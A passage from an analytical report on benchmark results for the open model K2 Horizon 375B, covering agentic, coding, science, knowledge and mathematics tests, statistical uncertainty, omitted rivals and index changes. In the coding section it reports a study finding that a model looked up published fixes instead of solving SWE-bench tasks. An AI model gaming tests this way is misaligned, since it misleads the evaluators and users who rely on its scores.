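IFM gives no margin of error for the 1,441 rating and doesn't say whose submissions the judges compared with the flagship's. The model's training data covered all of GDPval's occupations, partly in the same harness, which may have raised the rating. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* now anchors the scale to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1,600, so current ratings aren't comparable with those in the table.

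Apex-Agents covers longer assignments in investment banking, management consulting and law. A classifier selected 420 text-only tasks, the flagship attempted each once, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the results. The flagship passed 104 (24.8%), compared with 113 for GLM 5.2 and 100 for MiniMax-M3. Artificial Analysis runs its own version with 452 tasks, three attempts at each and a newer judge, so its scores aren't comparable with IFM's.

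AutomationBench, from the software company Zapier, tests models on routine business processes that span several applications. The model works in simulated versions of products such as Gmail, Slack and Salesforce, and programs check whether the applications end up in the right state. IFM used the public tasks. The flagship scored 25.3%, just behind GLM 5.2, and the closed models scored between 28.0% and 34.7%.

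### Customer service, tools and web research

In τ³-Banking, the model plays a bank's customer-service agent, and another language model plays the customer. The agent has to find the relevant rules in about 700 policy documents, totalling some 195,000 tokens, and then make the right changes to the customer's account. Some of the tools it needs appear only in those documents. The score depends mainly on the final state of the bank's database, so an agent that opens the wrong dispute fails even if it was polite to the customer.

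The flagship scored 34.0% on τ³-Banking, failing about two thirds of the time, as did nearly all its rivals. Artificial Analysis uses 97 tasks with five attempts at each, so GLM 5.2's lead of 0.6 points amounts to about three successes out of 485. The August update also revised tasks and corrected the grader, so older scores may not be comparable with these.

Among the agentic benchmarks, the flagship did best relative to its rivals on Toolathlon-Verified, which has 108 multi-step jobs that require a range of software tools. IFM used the benchmark's official harness and grading programs, allowed up to 100 steps per job and averaged three runs. The flagship scored 65.3%, 5.4 points more than GLM 5.2 and 11.6 more than MiniMax-M3.

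MCPMark also tests tool use, through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to outside software. IFM ran each task once and condensed the model's context whenever it reached 128,000 tokens. The flagship scored 67.7%, behind GLM 5.2 but well ahead of the other open-weight models. IFM lists 129 tasks, but no whole number of passes out of 129 rounds to 67.7%. 86 out of 127 does, so IFM may have left out two tasks.

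BrowseComp consists of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web but easy to check. The flagship scored 72.8%, more than 10 points behind MiniMax-M3, Luna and Sonnet 5. It used DeepSeek's method of clearing the earlier search history when the context reaches a limit, here 95,000 tokens, and then continuing. The rivals used other harnesses, so these scores compare whole search systems more than models. The flagship's fairly low score is still informative because IFM could choose a method that suited the model.

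WildClawBench tests models on open-ended everyday tasks in OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 graded the work, and IFM averaged three runs. The flagship scored 50.9%, ahead of only Nemotron 3 Ultra among the open-weight models. However, IFM used just 29 tasks, so each is worth 3.4 points. The flagship, in fourth place, trailed first-place MiniMax-M3 by the equivalent of full marks on 1.6 tasks.

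### Coding

Terminal-Bench 2.1 has 89 tasks in software engineering, system administration, data processing, model training and security. The model works in a live command-line session through a harness called Terminus 2, and an attempt succeeds only if it passes all of the task's tests. Artificial Analysis makes three attempts per task and allows up to 250 rounds of commands in each. IFM made eight attempts per task with the flagship, and 500 of the 712 attempts succeeded, or 70.2%.

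This score puts the flagship second among the open-weight models, five points ahead of MiniMax-M3. However, IFM's fine-tuning data included trajectories from Terminus 2, the harness used in this test. The score rose from 46.1% to 70.2% during fine-tuning, and some of that gain probably came from learning to operate this harness. Other developers may train on it too, so the ranking isn't necessarily unfair, but the flagship could do worse with an unfamiliar command-line tool.

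The model also had internet access during Terminal-Bench, whose solutions are public. On the version 2.0 leaderboard, the maintainers now score any attempt that relied on a solution found online as zero, according to Terminal-Bench's *leaderboard integrity update*. IFM's 70.2% counts every attempt that passed the tests, regardless of how the model passed them.

SciCode tests scientific programming in Python. The model gets a research problem divided into steps, with background written by scientists, and writes the code for one step at a time. The score is the share of steps whose code passes the tests. The flagship scored 42.7%, ahead of only Nemotron 3 Ultra, and all three closed models scored above 50%. After these figures were produced, Artificial Analysis raised the time limit for running the code from 60 to 300 seconds because the old limit had failed some correct but slow programs.

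SWE-Atlas-QnA requires a model to answer questions about how a software repository works. The flagship scored 48.4%, the highest of the four reported scores and two points ahead of GLM 5.2. IFM reports no scores for Nemotron 3 Ultra or the closed models and doesn't explain how it graded the answers.

In SWE-bench Pro, the model must change code in a real repository, usually to fix a bug or add a feature. The flagship scores 42.6%, close to Inkling's 43.1% and MiniMax-M3's 43.8%, but about four points behind GLM 5.2 and six behind Luna.

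Blocking the internet makes the SWE-bench Pro scores much more useful, because the tasks come from real projects whose developers have already published the solutions. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, a study by the coding-tool company Cursor, found that in 63% of its successful attempts, Claude Opus 4.8 had looked up the fix instead of working it out. Scores dropped sharply when Cursor restricted internet access and sealed the repositories' version history. IFM's strict mode lets the model contact only the server that runs it, which stops it from looking up fixes online, but IFM doesn't mention sealing the version history, where the model could also find them.

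### Is the flagship first or second on most tests?

Among the five open-weight models in the table, the flagship came first on two of the twelve tests and second on six, so IFM's claim holds for this group. (IFM's summary lists eight second places, but two of those are on tests of science and factual reliability.) The flagship placed in the top two on six of the eight agentic tests, but on only two of the four coding tests.

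GLM 5.2, which has twice as many parameters as the flagship, beat it on nine of the eleven benchmarks both were tested on. Its lead was under one point on τ³-Banking and AutomationBench and nearly eight points on Terminal-Bench and SciCode.

K2 Horizon 375B did well for its size against the other models. It beat Nemotron 3 Ultra on all eleven tests they shared, although Nemotron uses more than twice as many parameters per token. It won eight of twelve tests against each of Inkling, which is 2.6 times as large, and MiniMax-M3, the model closest to it in size. It lost to both on BrowseComp, WildClawBench, SciCode and SWE-bench Pro.

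### The rivals IFM left out

The claim is much weaker as a statement about all the open-weight models available at the time. In a separate table in *K2-Horizon*, IFM compares its 32B with Qwen3.8 27B, a dense open-weight model from Alibaba. IFM gives three agentic and coding scores for it:

| Benchmark | K2 Horizon 375B | Qwen3.8 27B | GLM 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ³-Banking | 34.0 | 48.0 | 34.6 |
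| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 70.2 | 79.8 | 77.9 |
| SciCode | 42.7 | 44.7 | 50.5 |

Qwen3.8 27B beat the flagship on all three benchmarks, and its τ³-Banking score is also higher than those of the three closed models. It uses more parameters per token than the flagship, 27 billion against 23 billion, but stores only a fourteenth as many, so it could run on far cheaper hardware.

Adding this model would drop the flagship to third on τ³-Banking and Terminal-Bench. The flagship could then be first or second on at most six of the twelve tests, which is half, not "most". IFM had these results early on, since they appear in its launch card for the 32B, *K2 Horizon 32B GGUF*.

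The absence of GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 also matters because Artificial Analysis ranked them highest among open-weight models in September. The next three, GLM-5.3 Flash, Qwen3.8 2.4T and DeepSeek V4 Pro, are missing too. Artificial Analysis (2026) had published results for Kimi K3 by 17 July, seven weeks before K2 Horizon's launch, but some of the others may have come out too late for IFM to include. Qwen3.8 2.4T, with 2.4 trillion parameters, is also not an obvious rival for a model with 375 billion.

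The omission of Kimi K3 is particularly notable because it was one of the flagship's two main teacher models in fine-tuning. IFM also left out the other, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, although Willison reported that Artificial Analysis ranked a July version of it ahead of MiniMax-M3. The flagship would not be expected to beat both teacher models, but including them would have shown how much of their ability it had picked up.

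### Against the closed models

IFM reports 29 agentic and coding scores for the three closed models on benchmarks where it also reports a score for the flagship. The flagship scored higher in six of these 29 comparisons. Its largest leads were on τ³-Banking, where it beat Terra by 5.3 points and Luna by 2.9. It also beat Sonnet 5 by 2.4 points on MCPMark. Its other three leads, over Luna on MCPMark and WildClawBench and over Terra on Toolathlon, were each under one point.

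IFM describes the flagship as competitive with closed models on agentic work, which is fair for tool use. On Toolathlon, it scored within about two points of GPT 5.6 Terra and GPT 5.6 Luna, though more than six behind Sonnet 5. The description is too generous for command-line work, where the flagship trailed Terra by 5.5 points, Sonnet 5 by 10.3 and Luna by 10.7. On SciCode, it trailed the three by 7 to 11 points. None of them was its maker's best model, so the flagship was further behind the frontier than these gaps show.

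### How much the small gaps mean

Many of these rankings depend on differences that could easily be due to chance. If two models with success rates p₁ and p₂ each attempt n tasks once, the standard error of the gap between them is roughly:

√( [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / n )

For the flagship and GLM 5.2 on Apex-Agents, this formula gives an error of 3.0 points, which is larger than the 2.1-point gap between them. The flagship leads MiniMax-M3 by only one point on the same test. The formula treats the two results as independent, but both models attempt the same tasks and tend to do worse on the same ones, so the true error is probably somewhat lower. Even so, a different set of tasks could put the flagship anywhere from first to third.

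Even the flagship's first place on Toolathlon is not certain. It leads GLM 5.2 by 5.4 points, with a standard error of 3.8 points if all 324 attempts are treated as independent. Repeated attempts at the same task tend to have the same outcome, so three runs of 108 tasks provide less information than 324 separate tasks would. The flagship's larger leads, such as those over Nemotron 3 Ultra on most tests, are much more certain.

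The choice of harness can matter as much as the choice of model. According to Backboard's *We Scored 91% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 With Kimi*, the company's harness solved 81 of the 89 tasks with Kimi K3 as the main model and DeepSeek V4 Flash as a helper. That would beat every score in IFM's table, although Backboard sells the harness and acknowledges that other runs did worse. Faulty tasks also affect results. Every model's score changed by 6 to 12 points when the maintainers fixed 31% of Terminal-Bench's tasks for version 2.1, according to a post collected in backlist's *Agentic benchmarks are riddled with defects*. Those changes are about as large as the flagship's gap to the closed models on this test.

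Artificial Analysis supplied the rivals' scores for four of the tests, so IFM had no control over those scores. The flagship came second on three of these tests and fourth on the other. Both of its first places came on tests where IFM ran the rivals itself, so those rankings rest entirely on IFM's own measurements. This isn't evidence of unfair treatment, and on Toolathlon the official harness limited IFM's freedom in running the test. IFM reported no decontamination results for any of these benchmarks, so it is also unclear whether they overlap with the training data.

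IFM's best answer to such doubts is that it published Eval360, its evaluation harness. Anyone can inspect the settings and, with enough computing power, rerun the open-weight models to see whether GLM 5.2 or MiniMax-M3 does better with different settings. Few developers make their comparisons this easy to challenge. IFM could have gone further by releasing the trajectories from its tests, which are not on its list of published files. Terminal-Bench now requires trajectories for every passing attempt on its 2.0 leaderboard. IFM's trajectories would let outsiders check individual results without paying to rerun all eight models, and would remain available after the closed models and the judge models have been withdrawn.

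## The developer's benchmarks: science, factual knowledge and mathematics

The flagship's weakest results are in science, where it beat none of the three closed models on any test. In *K2-Horizon*, IFM names expert-level scientific reasoning as the model's main gap. The model did better on long documents, and much better at declining questions it could not answer.

The table lists the other six results from IFM's launch comparison, with the same rivals and index version as before. All scores are percentages, and higher is better.

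| Test | K2 Horizon 375B | GLM 5.2 | MiniMax-M3 | Inkling | Nemotron 3 Ultra | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT 5.6 Terra | GPT 5.6 Luna | Flagship's open-weight rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | 32.0 | 41.1 | 39.0 | 31.9 | 28.4 | 41.3 | 38.5 | 39.5 | 3 of 5 |
| GPQA Diamond | 87.3 | 89.5 | 92.9 | 87.2 | 86.7 | 91.1 | 89.6 | 91.1 | 3 of 5 |
| CritPt | 8.6 | 20.9 | 3.7 | 5.4 | 3.1 | 16.9 | 22.9 | 20.6 | 2 of 5 |
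| AA-LCR | 76.0 | 76.7 | 80.3 | 73.3 | 71.0 | 77.0 | 73.3 | 78.3 | 3 of 5 |
| AA-Omniscience, accuracy | 23.0 | 24.3 | 16.7 | 41.6 | 22.6 | 40.1 | 45.5 | 42.7 | 3 of 5 |
| AA-Omniscience, non-hallucination | 74.7 | 73.7 | 81.6 | 32.3 | 70.3 | 60.6 | 10.2 | 7.4 | 2 of 5 |

These are the November figures. In the September model card, IFM reported a score of 21.0 for Luna on CritPt and rounded the rivals' AA-Omniscience scores to whole numbers.

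### Expert questions and research physics

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) consists of difficult questions from specialists in many academic subjects. In the "no tools" setting, where the model can't search the web or run code, the flagship answered 32.0% correctly. This was level with Inkling but 9.1 points behind GLM 5.2 and 6.5 to 9.3 points behind the closed models. The text-only version has 2,158 questions, so the standard error of the gap between two models is about 1.5 points, and chance is unlikely to explain the flagship's deficit.

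The models' scores differ much less on GPQA Diamond, which has 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. All eight models scored between 86.7% and 92.9%, a range of about 12 questions. The flagship effectively tied with Inkling and Nemotron 3 Ultra, while MiniMax-M3 answered about 11 more questions correctly than the flagship. Artificial Analysis has since dropped GPQA Diamond from its index, which now includes a version of HLE called HLE-Diamond and the hard subset of a new CritPt.

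CritPt tests research-level physics, and the model has to derive each answer rather than pick it from a list. Every score in the table fits a whole number of successes out of 350, which would be five attempts at each of 70 problems. On that basis, the flagship succeeded 30 times, compared with 73 for GLM 5.2 and 80 for GPT 5.6 Terra. The flagship came second among the open-weight models, ahead of Inkling with 19 successes, MiniMax-M3 with 13 and Nemotron with 11.

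The flagship's CritPt score would have been respectable earlier in the year. In April, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported scores of 4% to 12% for the three leading open-weight models and 27% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. But those open-weight models already scored 34% to 36% on HLE, above the flagship's score at its September launch.

### Why the flagship trails in science

IFM does not explain the gap. In discussing the results, it says only that HLE and CritPt leave room for improvement and that GLM 5.2 is far ahead of all other open-weight models on CritPt. The published scores and training details give some clues to the cause.

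Within the K2 Horizon family, larger models score higher. HLE scores rise from 14.0 for the 3.7B to 19.5 for the 7B, 25.2 for the 32B and 32.0 for the flagship, and the flagship's CritPt score is about three times the 32B's 2.9. But size can't explain why some rivals do better than the flagship on HLE. MiniMax-M3 has the same number of active parameters and only 14% more in total, but scored 7.0 points higher. Qwen3.8 27B, the small model that IFM left out of the launch table, scored 33.9. Inkling and Nemotron 3 Ultra are much larger than the flagship, and neither did better.

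The training data is a more likely cause, at least for CritPt. Only about 22% of the 9,220 tasks from IFM's best-documented science pipeline are in physics. IFM also preferred problems that an expert with a computer could solve in minutes, whereas CritPt's are closer to small research projects. Another set contains 565,699 science tutoring dialogues, two thirds of which are about chemical reactions. However, IFM did consider benchmark-style questions, and it began another of its science pipelines by collecting sources on topics relevant to the benchmarks.

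Post-training may also have stopped too early for science. Most of the flagship's gain on HLE after mid-training came in fine-tuning, so its score was still rising quickly in the last stage. The scientific-reasoning expert also trained with a limit of 64,000 tokens per attempt, the lowest of the five experts. IFM allowed its smaller models 256,000 tokens per question when it tested them on HLE.

The 32B's scores are further evidence that IFM's later training mainly helped agentic work. The launch card, *K2 Horizon 32B GGUF*, gives scores for a checkpoint labelled "Stage1". The 32B in the November report scored 26.0 points higher than that checkpoint on Terminal-Bench, but 2.4 points higher on HLE, 1.5 on CritPt and 0.5 on GPQA Diamond.

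No single cause explains the flagship's results on both HLE and CritPt, because MiniMax-M3 easily beats it on HLE but loses to it on CritPt. For HLE, differences in training are a better explanation than size. On CritPt, GLM 5.2's high score needs explaining more than the flagship's, which is not unusually low for an open-weight model. The reason for GLM 5.2's score is hard to trace because Z.ai has not released the model's training data.

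### Reading long documents

AA-LCR questions require combining information from several long documents. The flagship scored 76.0%, in the middle of a close group, ahead of GPT 5.6 Terra and one point behind Claude Sonnet 5. The scores are consistent with 100 questions attempted three times each, in which case GLM 5.2's lead of 0.7 points is two answers out of 300.

IFM had prepared the model for this kind of test with a set of 47,653 long-document conversations modelled on AA-LCR. They cover company filings, responses to government consultations, legal documents and similar material. Each question comes with 3 to 24 documents. To make sure that a question needed more than one document, IFM had a model try to answer it from each required document alone and discarded the question if any attempt succeeded.

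Even with this preparation, K2 Horizon scored lower than two much smaller open-weight models, Qwen3.8 27B (77.3) and Muse Glimmer 30B (80.0).

### Knowing less but inventing less

AA-Omniscience tests how many facts a model can recall without a search tool, and what it does when it can't recall them. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) defines two separate measures for this:

accuracy = correct answers / all questions

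hallucination rate = wrong answers / questions not answered correctly

Artificial Analysis reports the second as non-hallucination, which is 1 minus the hallucination rate. A model can raise this score by declining to answer instead of guessing.

Suppose the flagship and GPT 5.6 Luna each get 100 questions. The flagship answers 23 correctly. Its non-hallucination rate is 74.7%, so it gives wrong answers to about 19 of the other 77. It declines most of the remaining 58, though it may give partly correct answers to a few, which count as neither right nor wrong. The model card's rounded scores for Luna are 43% accuracy and a 7% non-hallucination rate, so Luna answers 43 correctly and gives wrong answers to 53 of the other 57.

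Luna gives almost twice as many correct answers as the flagship, but nearly three times as many wrong ones. The flagship is right on about 54% of the questions it attempts, compared with 45% for Luna.

Using the November figures, the same calculation gives these results per 100 questions for all eight models. The last column corresponds to the benchmark's combined score, the Omniscience Index, which subtracts wrong answers from correct ones and does not penalize declining to answer.

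| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined or partly correct | Correct minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K2 Horizon 375B | 23.0 | 19.5 | 57.5 | +3.5 |
| GLM 5.2 | 24.3 | 19.9 | 55.8 | +4.4 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 16.7 | 15.3 | 68.0 | +1.4 |
| Inkling | 41.6 | 39.5 | 18.9 | +2.1 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 22.6 | 23.0 | 54.4 | −0.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40.1 | 23.6 | 36.3 | +16.5 |
| GPT 5.6 Terra | 45.5 | 48.9 | 5.6 | −3.4 |
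| GPT 5.6 Luna | 42.7 | 53.1 | 4.2 | −10.4 |

A model that declined every question would score 100% on non-hallucination, so it is misleading for IFM to attribute the flagship's high score to "strong factual grounding". The flagship is cautious, and its knowledge is about average for the open-weight models. Claude Sonnet 5 is clearly a better source of facts, even though IFM emphasizes that the flagship beats all three closed models on non-hallucination by a wide margin. Claude Sonnet 5 gives only about four more wrong answers per 100 questions than the flagship and 17 more correct ones.

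The right balance between accuracy and non-hallucination depends on the use. In a legal or medical search, a wrong answer can do much more harm than no answer, while someone brainstorming may prefer a guess. Artificial Analysis now puts more weight on knowledge. Version 5.0 of its index gives 10% to accuracy and 5% to non-hallucination, according to Raschka's *AA Intelligence Index*.

### What the abstention training changed

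The flagship's tendency to decline questions rather than answer them wrongly came almost entirely from post-training. Between the end of mid-training and release, its non-hallucination score rose from 15.1% to 74.7%, mostly during fine-tuning, while its accuracy fell only from 23.5% to 23.0%. Wrong answers fell from about 65 to about 19 per 100 questions.

This result is impressive because the released model evidently withholds, at least roughly, the answers that are likely to be wrong. The model originally answered about 88 questions out of 100 and ended up answering about 42. Withholding answers at random would have reduced the number of correct ones by the same proportion, to about 11, but 23 remained.

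The training examples help explain this. For each question in its abstention set, IFM generated four responses and kept only those that were fully correct or declined to answer, so the same question could appear with both kinds of response. IFM doesn't name the model that wrote the responses. If it was one of the teacher models, the flagship was partly learning which questions the teacher could answer, and these may differ from the ones the flagship can answer.

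The model may also guess more in everyday use, if users ask for facts without inviting it to decline. IFM generated these examples with AA-Omniscience's own prompt, which explicitly allows the model to decline, and reports no test of factual questions under other prompts.

### Competition and school mathematics

MBZUAI advertised "top-tier performance in every size class" in mathematics, among other areas, but neither IFM's launch table for the flagship nor the November table of final results includes a mathematics competition. IFM published competition scores for its three smallest models, while the flagship's only reported competition scores come from checkpoints at the end of each mid-training stage.

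IFM used two mathematics tests at this stage, AIME 2026 and GSM8K. AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a contest for strong secondary-school students. Its two 2026 papers have 30 problems in total, each with a whole-number answer, and IFM averaged the results of 32 attempts at each problem. GSM8K consists of primary-school word problems that take a few steps of arithmetic.

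| Model | AIME 2026 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| K2 Horizon 375B, stage 1 | 81.3 | 95.7 |
| K2 Horizon 375B, stage 2 | 89.2 | 95.5 |
| K2 Horizon 375B, stage 3 | 91.9 | 95.3 |
| K2 Horizon 375B, stage 4 | 92.5 | 95.1 |
| GLM-4.7 | 91.8 | 92.9 |
| GLM-5.1 | 90.0 | 91.5 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 90.0 | 91.4 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 85.8 | 90.0 |

The flagship gained 11.2 points on AIME during mid-training and ended that stage ahead of all four rivals, which had been through full post-training. The released model probably scores at least as high, since the 7B and 3.7B models each gained 2.6 points between the end of mid-training and release.

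K2 Horizon 375B leads GLM-4.7 on AIME by only 0.7 points, or a fifth of one problem, and the test barely separates the flagship from IFM's smaller models. At the same stage, the 32B scored 92.2, the 36B-A4B scored 92.1 and the 3.7B scored 88.2. The Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT) would have been more informative, but IFM gives no HMMT score for the flagship. The released 7B scores 90.2 on AIME 2026 but only 77.8 on the February 2026 HMMT, which leaves a larger model more room to do better.

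Benchmark problems may also have leaked into the training data. IFM searched the pre-training data for benchmark questions and found no copies of AIME 2025 problems, but the published results of that search don't cover AIME 2026.

GSM8K no longer separates capable models. The flagship's score fell slightly at every stage, even as it got much better at harder mathematics. The 7B and the flagship both scored 95.1. In IFM's harness, Qwen3.5 4B scored 95.2, nearly four points more than Qwen3.5-397B, which has about 100 times as many parameters and is unlikely to be worse at arithmetic.

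When nearly every model answers nearly every question correctly, the remaining errors may have little to do with ability. Truong's *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* describes three common faults: ambiguous questions, wrong answer keys, and graders that reject a correct answer because of its format, such as "4.00" instead of "4". The flagship missed only about 65 of GSM8K's 1,319 questions, so a few dozen such faults could decide the ranking. IFM also found 5,218 matches with GSM8K test questions in its training data, and may have trained the flagship on some of them before removing them.

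### Finding mistakes in research papers

MathErrataBench, IFM's most demanding mathematics test, has models review research papers. They have to notice errors such as a proof step that doesn't follow or a theorem that is stated too strongly, whereas most mathematical benchmarks have a final answer to check. IFM built the test because it had little training data for this kind of review and wanted to measure the gap before its next release.

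The model receives the full source text of a preprint, a paper posted online before formal publication. It lists the problems it finds, giving the location, the type of statement affected, the severity and an explanation for each. The benchmark has 200 preprints, mostly in numerical analysis, the study of methods for approximate calculation.

To find errors, IFM started from corrections that authors made in later versions of their own preprints. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) presents an earlier benchmark of 91 errors from 83 published papers, all serious enough to have led to a correction or retraction. Other researchers have inserted artificial errors into sound papers, but IFM thinks these can look unnatural.

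This gave 717 known issues, or between three and four per paper, not counting typos and matters of style. In one example, a theorem has a method's error shrinking with the fourth power of the step size, but the formula gives only the third power. Halving the step would therefore cut the error by a factor of 8 instead of 16.

IFM rated each issue by how much work it takes to repair. A minor issue has a short, routine fix. A moderate one needs a new argument or a somewhat weaker claim. Only 47 issues are serious, which means that repairing them, if possible at all, would require an essentially new proof or giving up a major part of the result.

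GPT 5.6 Luna compared each model's list with the known issues to identify which ones the model had found. The main score is the share of the 717 known issues that the model found. A stricter score counts an issue only if the model also gets its severity and type exactly right and, where relevant, names the correct theorem or lemma.

**Results.** IFM tested the flagship, five closed models and five other open-weight models. Each reviewed every paper once.

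| Model | Access | Issues found | Serious issues found | Found and described exactly | Papers with every issue found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Closed | 77.4% | 95.7% | 42.0% | 46.0% |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | Closed | 54.1% | 83.0% | 22.5% | 17.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Closed | 53.8% | 80.9% | 30.1% | 24.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Closed | 51.9% | 78.7% | 26.4% | 16.5% |
| GLM-5.3 | Open-weight | 51.5% | 89.4% | 25.2% | 17.0% |
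| Kimi K3 | Open-weight | 48.8% | 68.1% | 26.5% | 17.0% |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro-RL | Open-weight | 36.8% | 63.8% | 19.5% | 14.0% |
| K2 Horizon 375B | Fully open | 35.7% | 55.3% | 15.5% | 12.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Open-weight | 33.5% | 57.4% | 13.8% | 9.5% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Open-weight | 30.7% | 57.4% | 15.8% | 8.5% |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | Closed | 21.6% | 53.2% | 9.6% | 6.0% |

The flagship found 256 issues, placing eighth of the eleven. IFM points out that it nearly matched MiMo-V2.6-Pro-RL, which has 1.02 trillion parameters, without any training for this task. Its training did include numerical analysis, the largest group among the tasks that IFM's science pipeline built from research papers.

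The flagship dropped to tenth on serious issues, finding 26 of the 47. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash each found 27.

These scores measure how many known issues a model finds, but not how many false alarms it raises. IFM did not penalize extra reports, because its list of issues is incomplete and some of them may be real mistakes. This favours models that report many problems. GPT-6 Astra listed about 15 per paper, against 2 to 7 for the others, so its large lead may partly reflect its longer lists.

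Sol, Fable 5.1 and Gemini-3.8-Flash ran at medium effort while the other models used their highest setting, so the flagship could trail Sol and Fable by more than the results show. Luna, the judge, comes from the same company as Astra and Sol, and IFM did not measure whether Luna favoured them.

Models were worst at spotting where a paper's text claimed more than its mathematics supported. On average, they found 35% of these overclaims, compared with 50% of the issues in formal results. The flagship found 27% of the overclaims, 41% of the issues in formal results and only a quarter of the faulty algorithms.

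Astra found every issue in 92 of the 200 papers, and the flagship did so in 24. In 85 papers, no model found every issue. The eleven models together found all but 72 of the 717 issues, and one of those 72 was serious. The flagship got the details exactly right for fewer than half of the issues it found.

By then, other AI systems were producing new mathematics. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Month AI Conquered Math* describes results from July and August 2026, including a refutation of the 153-year-old Maxwell conjecture and ten advances by OpenAI on long-standing open problems. Success is still far from routine. In *FrontierMath Erdos*, a test of 68 open problems with a budget of $300 for each, GPT-6 Astra scored 3% and four other AIs scored zero. IFM has not reported any attempts at open problems by the flagship.

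## Outside tests and what outsiders can check

Artificial Analysis appears to be the only established evaluator that has tested the flagship. On 3 September 2026, launch day, it scored the model 47 on its Intelligence Index and called its agentic performance relatively strong, in a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *MBZUAI's K2 Horizon 375B Leaps 30 Points and Ships Its Weights Free* (2026). That was 30 points above the predecessor, which must therefore have scored about 17. The predecessor was probably K2-V2, since Artificial Analysis's page on K2-V2 now points readers to K2 Horizon. That page no longer shows an index score, so nobody can repeat the comparison on the current version.

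Part of the gain comes from a change in the model's purpose. Three of the nine tests in the index at the time required the model to work as an agent, and K2-V2 had only a simple round of fine-tuning.

### How well the 47 fits IFM's own figures

The launch score comes from version 4.1.1 of the index, in which Artificial Analysis combined nine tests: GDPval-AA, τ³-Banking, Terminal-Bench 2.1, SciCode, Humanity's Last Exam, GPQA Diamond, CritPt, AA-LCR and AA-Omniscience. IFM's launch table also includes all nine, with two rows for AA-Omniscience, so a simple average of IFM's figures for these tests should be close to 47.

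The table below weights each test equally, averages the two AA-Omniscience scores and converts an Elo rating R to (R − 500)/20, the scale Artificial Analysis later used. The two rivals' index scores come from Willison (2026), *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*.

| Model | Average of the nine results in IFM's table | Artificial Analysis's index score | Difference |
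|---|---|---|---|
| K2 Horizon 375B | 49.6 | 47 | 2.6 |
| GLM 5.2 | 54.5 | 53 | 1.5 |
| GPT 5.6 Luna | 52.5 | 52 | 0.5 |

The rivals' results in these rows come mostly from Artificial Analysis, so their differences show roughly how much error the equal weights introduce. The flagship's difference is one or two points larger. IFM may have scored its own model slightly generously, but the true weights or ordinary variation between runs could also explain those extra points. If IFM's scores on these tests are too high, the average excess is small.

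The agreement is less independent than it looks, because IFM copied the index's choice of tests and the two rankings share many of the rivals' scores. The 47 is good evidence that IFM ran these nine tests properly, but it doesn't support the results in the other eight rows of the launch table, which include both of the flagship's first places among open-weight models.

Artificial Analysis probably also tested the model through IFM's service rather than running the downloaded weights itself. It had a score on launch day, and in November it still listed IFM as the only host.

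### Why the score fell to 37.8, 31 and then 18

Three days after the launch, LLMBase's *K2 Horizon 375B A23B* listed the flagship's intelligence score as 37.8. LLMBase takes its benchmark figures from Artificial Analysis where they are available, so the two differing scores almost certainly come from different versions of the index.

On 4 September, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced version 4.1.1 with version 4.2. It removed GPQA Diamond, on which the best models had nearly reached the maximum score, and added two tests. AA-Briefcase is a set of multi-week office projects involving thousands of files, and GDP.pdf tests reasoning over long professional documents. GPT-6 Astra had the highest score on GDP.pdf, at only 33.2%.

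LLMBase doesn't name the version behind its figure, but the figure is consistent with version 4.2. Tests that also appear in IFM's table make up 75% of that version's weight, and IFM's scores on them contribute 31.6 points. To add the remaining 6.2 of a possible 25 points, the model would have to average about 25% on the two new tests, which is plausible for a model of this standard.

Artificial Analysis released version 4.3 on 7 September, replacing Terminal-Bench 2.1 with the harder Terminal-Bench 4.0 and τ³-Banking with AutomationBench-AA. It had released version 5.0 by the start of November.

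| When listed | Index version | K2 Horizon 375B | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 September | 4.1.1 | 47 | GLM 5.2 53, Qwen3.8 27B 52, GPT 5.6 Luna 52 |
| 6 September | 4.2 (inferred) | 37.8 | – |
| Late October | 4.3.2 (inferred) | 31 | On version 4.3: GPT 5.6 Luna 38, DeepSeek V4 Pro 36 |
| Mid-November | 5.0.1 | 18 | Kimi K3.1 Pro 46, Qwen3.8 27B 20 |

Other models' scores also fell between versions 4.1.1 and 4.3, by 14 points for Luna and 17 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The flagship scored about 90% as much as Qwen3.8 27B on both version 4.1.1 and version 5.0.1. The drop from 47 to 18 is therefore not evidence that the model got worse or that the first score was wrong.

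None of the nine tests that produced the score of 47 is in the current index in the same form. Artificial Analysis says version 5.0.1 gives a quarter of the weight each to knowledge work, coding, science and general ability. The heaviest single tests, at 15% each, are AA-Briefcase, FrontierCode 2.0 (changes to open-source software) and Terminal-Bench-Science (research tasks on a command line). AA-Omniscience also counts for 15%. The flagship is text-only, which puts it at a small disadvantage on GDP.pdf and Humanity's Last Exam, where models that accept images receive pictures.

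### Tokens and speed

The flagship generated 130 million output tokens on the index's tests in October, according to Artificial Analysis. The median for open-weight models with more than 150 billion parameters was 140 million, so unusually long reasoning doesn't explain the flagship's score.

K2 Horizon 375B produced 119 tokens per second at that point, compared with a median of 75, but users waited 17 seconds for the first token, compared with a median of about two. By mid-November its measured speed had risen to 224 tokens per second. The weights had not changed, so the increase must have come from how IFM served the model. IFM charged nothing for access, so Artificial Analysis's cost figure of $0 per task is useless to anyone who plans to run the model on rented or purchased chips.

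### Standing among open-weight models

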